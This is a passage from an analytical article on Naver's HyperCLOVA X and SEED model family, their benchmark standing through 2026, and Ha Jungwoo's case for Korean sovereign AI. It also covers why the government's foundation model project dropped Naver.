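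Naver also built KoSBi, a set of biased and harmless Korean sentences for training filters. According to Futurium's *HyperCLOVA X*, which Naver Cloud wrote, filters trained on it cut unsafe output by 16.47%.

### SEED and THINK

In April 2025 Naver released the first open models in the family, called SEED, with 3 billion, 1.5 billion and 0.5 billion parameters. The largest could also process images and video. Korean companies could use the models commercially for free, and Naver counted more than 500,000 downloads within a month. According to *Naver claims its open source HyperClova AI models can rival ChatGPT 4o*, Sung told reporters that about 42% of some 300 internal projects used versions of HyperCLOVA X with fewer than 3 billion parameters. He compared Naver's models with ChatGPT on Korean and cost, but the article cites no test results for the comparison.

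HyperCLOVA X THINK, Naver's first reasoning model, followed in June. It could work through a problem at length before answering, or answer at once if the user preferred. *HyperCLOVA X THINK* (2025) describes training on about 6 trillion tokens of Korean and English, 40 times as many as in the main tests of 2021, followed by another trillion of higher quality. The model could take in 128,000 tokens at a time. Part of its later training used problems whose answers a program could check, so the reward no longer depended only on human preferences.

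Good Korean text was still scarce. In a sample of raw pages, Naver's filters kept 19.8% of the blog posts, 2.4% of the forum pages and 0.3% of the general web. This fits the finding by Shin's team that blogs were Naver's best source. Naver had its own models rewrite documents and generate new ones to fill gaps in subjects such as law, education and history.

Naver (2025) compared THINK with three Chinese models from Alibaba (Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B) and one Korean model, LG's EXAONE-Deep-32B. By Naver's own measurements, THINK beat all four in general Korean ability, Korean culture and language, and following instructions. Kim (2025) pointed out in *Looking at Naver's reasoning AI report card* that it was slightly behind in mathematics and coding. Naver also reported that a version with vision matched or beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on science and mathematics questions from the Korean college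 entrance exam. The main baselines, though, were open models of moderate size, whereas in 2024 the main baseline had been the strongest American system.

Naver released SEED Think, a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, in July 2025. Naver (2025) put the model's training cost at 1% of what global competitors spent on theirs. The THINK team had planned to make its open model by removing parameters from a larger model and training the smaller one to imitate the original. If Naver made SEED Think this way, the 1% presumably excludes the cost of the larger model.

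### The models of December 2025

The next SEED Think, with 32 billion parameters, came out on 29 December 2025 and can read images as well as text. Anyone can download it, and its licence allows commercial use under certain conditions. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) compares it with models of similar size. It scored 87.4 on HAE-RAE, where LG's EXAONE 4.0 scored 64.3, and 71.3 on KMMLU, where EXAONE scored 75.2. The paper's text says the model beat EXAONE on most Korean tests and gives KoBALT, a language test, as the exception, but in the paper's table the exception is KMMLU.

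The figures for Alibaba's Qwen3-VL are harder to interpret. The table lists its KMMLU score as 47.4, with 72.1 in brackets. The team marked an answer wrong if its program couldn't find the answer in the model's output, so the higher figure may include answers the program missed. Qwen was slightly ahead of Naver's model on KMMLU by that figure, but well behind on HAE-RAE, where it scored 72.9.

The team also tested the model on the mathematics papers of the latest college entrance exam. It scored 89 to 92, depending on the elective subject, above the estimated cut-offs of 85 to 87 for the top 4% of students. The model had an advantage over students because it produced 64 solutions to each question and gave the most common answer.

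Naver had also begun to test its models as agents. In one benchmark, the model acts as a customer service worker while another model plays the customer. With GPT-4.1 as the customer, Naver's model completed 65% of the telecom tasks, behind OpenAI's GPT-5.1 at 81%. With GPT-5.1 as the customer, Naver's model completed 92%, while GPT-5.1 again completed 81%. Because Naver's score changed by 27 points with the customer, the telecom result is a weak basis for ranking the two models. GPT-5.1 was ahead on airline and retail tasks whichever model played the customer.

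Naver released a smaller model alongside this one and described it in *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026). Sung is among the researchers credited with training it.

### Standing in late 2026

Artificial Analysis, an outside firm, runs the same tests on models from many developers. The 32-billion-parameter SEED Think scored 44 on the firm's Intelligence Index, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Cloud Inference AI Model Listed on Global Benchmark* (30 December 2025). That placed it second among Korean models, one point behind Motif 12.7B, from the start-up Motif Technologies.

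The same model has much lower scores on other pages, with 24 in Dataconomy's *HyperCLOVA X SEED Think (32B)* and 11.4 in Opper's *HyperCLOVA X SEED Think (32B)*, which labels its score as coming from a previous version of the index. Almost certainly the index changed and the model did not, so the three scores can't be compared. The model's rank is more useful, and Opper's undated ranking puts it in the middle, at 263rd of 526 models.

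Motif 3 was the leading Korean model by September 2026. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) puts it comfortably ahead of the two best American open models on the index, Inkling and Nemotron 3 Ultra, and calls it the best open model from outside China. The paper gives no score for HyperCLOVA X, but a model in the middle of the full list scores far below all three. The gap to closed American models is also large. In LLMBase's *Model Comparison*, which combines several reasoning tests, Grok 4.6 scores 66.2 and SEED Think scores 25.8 points lower.

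This is partly because 32 billion parameters is small for a leading model. SEED Think's individual results are also uneven. It completed 87% of the telecom tasks in Artificial Analysis's run, between Naver's two figures, but scored only 6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. None of the tests Opper lists is about Korea, so they don't measure the Korean knowledge in which Naver's models have done best.

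Much of Naver's recent work has gone into models for particular uses. In *'독자 AI' 다음 수는?*, the ZDNet Korea reporter 이 (2026) describes the search model behind AI Tab, Naver's AI search service, which launched fully in June 2026 and has since passed 10 million users. Naver built the model on HyperCLOVA X technology and adjusted its size and structure to make it respond faster. Also in June, Naver Cloud released SEED 4B, which handles several kinds of input and is small enough to run on drones and tactical vehicles. A Naver representative told the reporter that HyperCLOVA X is still the foundation for this work and that the company continues to increase the model's parameter count.

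## Ha's argument that Korea could build its own models, and how it fared to 2026

Ha cited Naver's models as evidence that Korea could build competitive AI of its own. Whether the models support that claim depends on what "competitive" means. Naver had shown by 2021 that a Korean company could train a large model. In Korean, HyperCLOVA X later beat GPT-4 on vocabulary and history but not on professional exams. No Naver model has equalled the world's best overall.

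### What Ha argued while at Naver

In September 2021 Kang quoted Ha as promising to pursue "global AI competitiveness" through long-term research and to strengthen Korea's AI industry. That goal fits any of the three meanings. The same month, Ha and three colleagues made the untested boast that HyperCLOVA was the best in the world at Korean, which required only that it beat other models in that language.

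By January 2024 Ha was presenting Naver's experience as something to sell abroad. In Asia Economy's *Naver Recognized for 'Korean AI' Sovereignty... Joins 'European AI Alliance'*, he called Europe "a major axis for global expansion". He said Europeans were trying to build their own AI but had no large platforms or applications, so Naver had many openings there.

To help another country, Naver needs to be able to train a large model and needs methods that work in a language for which it has no blog data. Its early deals are weak evidence of that. A $100 million contract with the Saudi government in October 2023 was for a digital twin, a virtual copy of a real place, not a language model. Asia Economy's *Only Sovereign AI Survives... Local Champions Succeed Globally* lists a 2024 memorandum on Arabic models with a subsidiary of the oil company Saudi Aramco and a 2024 agreement with a Philippine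 internet provider. Talks with Deutsche Telekom had produced no contract.

Ha was less confident in August 2024. He told MLex that Korea had started early but now feared losing the race, because countries other than the US and China were catching up with multibillion-dollar support packages. He advised the government and parliament to pass narrower laws promoting the industry, and to educate users, rather than focus on one comprehensive AI law. His warning also weakens the argument based on HyperCLOVA, since having trained a model early is little evidence of a country's position three years later.

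Naver made a fuller case in *Sovereign AI, a crucial challenge of the AI era* (2024), which argues that models trained mostly on American data will overlook or distort other cultures, and that relying on another country's AI could undermine a nation's economic independence. Naver also offered HyperCLOVA X as a base for other countries to build models in their own languages.

On Futurium, Naver Cloud added an argument about cost, citing an experiment in which Korean text cost 347% more than English text to process with GPT-4. That was a good argument at the time, but OpenAI's newer tokenizers have since narrowed the gap. Naver Cloud's example of cultural ignorance was a popular joke about ChatGPT, which made up a story when asked about the time the 15th-century King Sejong threw a MacBook. But a chatbot that accepts a false premise may do so on any subject, so the joke is weak evidence that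 Koreans need a Korean model.

### The "world's third" model

In its essay, Naver also calls HyperCLOVA "just the third LLM in the world". This is true only if we count models about as big as GPT-3, in which case HyperCLOVA comes after GPT-3 and Huawei's PanGu-Alpha. Developers had been training smaller large language models for years.

The count depends on which models are included, though. Naver has to leave out models that use only a small part of their parameters for each token, because Google researchers had described one with 1.6 trillion parameters, Switch Transformer, in January 2021. A lower size threshold would add Alibaba's 27-billion-parameter PLUG, which came out before HyperCLOVA, in April 2021. With a threshold of 100 billion parameters, the claim depends on Naver's untested 204-billion-parameter model. Naver doesn't name the second model in its essay, and the only Chinese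 models it lists are Baidu's Ernie Bot and Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen, both from 2023.

Even if Naver was third, that would show only that it could train a very large model early.

### Objections and replies

Korea has less money for AI than its rivals. Asia Economy cited a ranking by the British firm Tortoise Intelligence that put Korea sixth in AI overall but 18th in private investment. Naver argued in its 2024 essay that a model specialising in one language needs less data and fewer chips. That may be enough to do better in Korean, but it doesn't help much in matching the world's best models. Ha later turned to public money as the answer. On 8 September 2026 he said that private companies outside the US and China could not compete properly on their own, according to 안's *하정우 "2030년까지 AI 골든타임…정책 연속성·실행력 중요"* (2026).

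**Open models.** At a press conference on 31 August 2026, reported in full in *프론티어 AI, 우리 스스로 만들어야* (최 and 안, 2026), Ha himself raised the objection that Korea could download a strong foreign model and adapt it. He said that anyone who thinks foreign open models are enough will see no need for Korea to develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. But he argued that a gap in access to intelligence would lead to a gap in almost every industry, and that developers might withhold their strongest models or governments might restrict them.

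The Korea Times' *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (2026) reports that he cited a recent example, an American export control on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model in June, and warned that such controls could return at any time. This is a good reason not to depend on closed models, but a weaker argument against open ones, because nobody can take back a model that Koreans have already downloaded. Ha's reply works only if open models fall well behind closed ones or stop appearing. Korea's own model must also be close to the world's best to replace what Korea had lost.

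Naver had a commercial interest in Ha's argument. Ha told MLex that Naver was promoting sovereign AI as a business model. Kim Jin-hyung, an emeritus professor at KAIST, told Asia Economy in August 2024 that Naver seemed to believe it could do business by making AI for Middle Eastern and Southeast Asian languages, though he was describing the strategy more than attacking it. The same article mentions a suggestion that Naver might also find it easier to win government support as domestic models became more important. This commercial motive is a reason to trust outside tests over Naver's, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

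Koreans may prefer foreign services, which would leave Korean models with weak demand. Ha has largely accepted that this is a risk, and by autumn 2026 he was saying that Korean models had to win paying users.

*Hankyoreh 21*'s *소버린 AI 시대, 우리가 기억해야 할 것들* (2026) warns that patriotism and talk of international competition hide the fact that people are losing rights over their data and democratic control of AI. At the August press conference, Ha proposed licences and revenue sharing for copyright holders. His proposal answers only part of the objection, because ordinary users also supply training data, and Ha wants to use more of their data.

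### From Naver to the government

Ha became President Lee's first senior secretary for AI in June 2025 and led the launch of the National AI Strategy Committee, which Lee set up to coordinate policy. He resigned in April 2026 to run in a parliamentary by-election in Busan. Lee named him the committee's full-time vice-chair, a post with the rank of minister, on 30 August, and he took office the next day.

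The independent foundation model project began during his first months in government. On 4 August 2025 the science ministry chose five consortia, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, the start-up Upstage and NC AI. It praised them for seeking to build models "from scratch", according to The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025). The target was at least 95% of the performance of the latest global models, according to Asia Economy, and the support included more than 1,000 chips. The state was therefore aiming for much more than an advantage in Korean.

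### Why the ministry dropped Naver

Naver entered its 32-billion-parameter model, SEED Think. The model's vision encoder turns images into vectors the language model can process. Critics noticed that this encoder resembled the one in Alibaba's Qwen, and Naver acknowledged using Qwen's, according to Digital Today's *Naver Cloud not reviewing second bid for national AI project*.

On 15 January 2026 the ministry eliminated Naver Cloud and NC AI. Only NC AI had scored too low to advance. The ministry scored the teams out of 100, with 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for experts' assessments and 25 for users' assessments. LG came first with 90.2, and the five teams averaged 79.7. The ministry withheld Naver's total, but Digital Today reports that Naver was among the top four. That would have been enough to advance, since the ministry had planned to drop only one team.

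Naver failed on independence. The project notice defined an independent model as one developed in Korea from design to pre-training, rather than a foreign model with some fine-tuning. At a minimum, the ministry required teams that used open-source components to reset the weights, the parameters learned in training, and train them again themselves. Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026) translates the briefing, at which Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said that, according to Naver's technical report, the company had used an open model's weights unchanged in both its video and audio encoders. The common account that Naver lost its place over a part from Qwen is therefore right but leaves out the audio encoder.

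Naver argued that it had its own encoder and that the borrowed part was a small share of the system. The ministry did not consider this because Naver had explained it too late. According to Asia Economy's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026), Ryu also said that, as far as he knew, Naver had not asked beforehand whether it could use the encoders.

The ministry had a fair case under its minimum condition, but its rules could have been clearer. The definition in the notice is mainly about fine-tuned foreign models and is unclear about teams that train the language model themselves but borrow another part. Ryu said the guidelines included examples and officials had explained them at information sessions. He also promised more specific standards for the next round, with scores based on how much training a team had done itself.

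Two other teams, Upstage and SK Telecom, had also faced accusations of copying. The ministry said experts had criticised how they credited other people's work, but had treated this as an ethical shortcoming rather than a technical failure.

The decision also depended on what the ministry meant by sovereignty. It wanted models that no foreign company could control, and it accepted that Naver's borrowed encoders had no licence restrictions, so Alibaba could hardly have switched them off. But Naver had not shown in its entry that it could build and improve those parts itself. This would have mattered less under Naver's own 2024 definition, in which AI sovereignty depended on whether a model reflected a country's culture and values, not on whether the country had developed the technology.

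Naver said it respected the government's judgement and was not considering a second attempt, although the ministry had opened a place for another team. Kakao and NC AI also declined to compete for the place, as The Financial News' *Backlash after 'Team Korea AI' loses in first round* (2026) reports.

Ha said little in public about his former employer's entry. A week before the decision, Asia Economy's *Paik Kyung-hoon and Ha Jungwoo Call for "Strict and Transparent Review"* reported that he and the science minister had agreed that the review should be strict and transparent. Both had worked for companies in the contest, Ha for Naver and the minister for LG.

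### The second round

Motif Technologies took the vacant place but was eliminated after one round. On 18 August 2026 the ministry kept Upstage, SK Telecom and LG AI Research, which were still the only teams left when Ha took office. Motif had come first on the Artificial Analysis index. In *Reason for AAII No. 1 Motif's Elimination*, Kim (2026) reports that Ryu called Motif's technology world-class but said it had rated lower than the others for usability. After complaints about a "blind evaluation", the ministry released the scores two days later.

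The two eliminations make the project a poor measure of what Korean companies can do. Motif 3, the leading Korean model by September, came from a team the state had dropped. Motif 3 is better evidence for Ha's claim that Korea can build strong models than anything Naver has released.

The ministry itself had doubts about the project. It had planned to choose two finalists and spend a year from 2027 bringing their models up to world standard. In August an official told Money Today (2026) that the ministry was seriously considering a complete overhaul, including whether to concentrate its resources on fewer teams. Money Today's *Second round of the extended match* (2026) reports that the ministry might put all its resources into a single large model. Ha agreed that the method needed another look, and at the August press conference he asked whether it was still valid and how else Korea might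 narrow the gap with frontier models. In September he said both rounds had been disappointing in some respects and promised better criteria.

### Naver and Nvidia

Naver continued to train HyperCLOVA X outside the project. In June 2026, *네이버 차세대 AI 모델, '사용량 1위' 中 넘어 글로벌 주도권 잡는다* (현, 2026) reported that Naver was developing a 500-billion-parameter version to compete with Chinese models in the second half of the year, mainly on performance relative to the number of tokens used. Naver was still enlarging the model in late October. It had won state backing again in September, when the government chose a consortium led by Naver Cloud to develop a model for cybersecurity, according to The Korea Herald's *Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project* (2026).

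At the same time, Naver moved closer to the American chipmaker Nvidia. In June it announced that it would use Nvidia's open Nemotron models and development tools to improve HyperCLOVA X, and that the two companies would research training together. 김미정 (2026), in *네이버, 엔비디아 기술로 AI 고도화*, quotes an unnamed person in the Korean AI industry who feared that Naver's ability to build its own models could weaken, and who asked who would own the weights if Naver used Nvidia's models in training. That is a serious question for a company that sells sovereign AI, though the announcement doesn't mean that Naver will stop training models from scratch.

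The money for Naver's data centres is also largely foreign. In a $10 billion project announced in July, the investment firm Brookfield will provide up to $9 billion and Nvidia $1 billion, according to AAP's *NAVER Partners with Brookfield and NVIDIA*. Naver will pay any remainder.

### Ha's argument in autumn 2026

Ha now defines sovereign AI broadly enough to include such partnerships. In a speech on 2 September, he said that it covers electricity, chips, data centres, networks and the use of AI in factories, as well as models that are trained on a lot of Korean and understand Korean culture. He argued that Korea can't do everything itself, so it should choose which abilities to develop and fill the gaps with foreign partners on its own initiative (최, 2026, *하정우, "AI 데이터센터는 토큰 공장"⋯소버린 AI '전력'까지 넓혔다*). By this standard, Naver's borrowed encoder looks like a reasonable choice, although it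 broke the ministry's rule.

He also wanted Korea to become an "exporter of intelligence". He argued that its data centres should use Korean chips and models to produce valuable output, such as instructions for robots in foreign shipyards, because renting the buildings to American companies would leave little of the profit in Korea. He admitted that Korea lacked the undersea cables for this, and compared its connections to an unpaved road with one or two lanes.

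In the same speech he ranked Korea third in basic AI technology and foundation models, behind the US and China, though a country in third place can still be far behind. To show how fast AI was improving, he said the best models had gone from under 10 points on Humanity's Last Exam in late 2024 to between 50 and 60. Naver's SEED Think scored 6% on the same exam.

On 8 September Ha said he wanted an AI industry that could keep going, at home and abroad, as the state withdrew its funding. The plan started with AI for All (모두의 AI), a government programme. People would use AI assistants, their use would produce data to train better models, and those models would attract more users. Once people valued the services enough to pay, the state could reduce its support. The plan depends on Koreans choosing these assistants over foreign ones. According to a ZDNet Korea headline of 6 October, Ha said that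 models in the foundation model project had to go beyond test scores and become ones that people chose.

Later that month he found support for the policy in a Boston Consulting Group (BCG) ranking. Korea and Japan had joined its top group of "AI Pioneers" for the first time, alongside the US, China, Britain, Canada and Singapore. In a Facebook post on 20 October, Ha said that the model project and the spending on chips were winning international recognition and producing results, and that the real contest was only beginning (장, 2026, *韓 AI 선도국 진입, 독자 모델·인프라 투자 결실*).

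BCG praised Korea's ability to develop its own models, but it was assessing how exposed more than 75 economies are to AI and how ready they are to use it. It counts policy and investment as part of readiness, so a government can improve its country's position partly by spending more, whether or not the resulting models are good. In 2026 BCG also added indicators for computing power and home-built models, which may have helped Korea into the top group.
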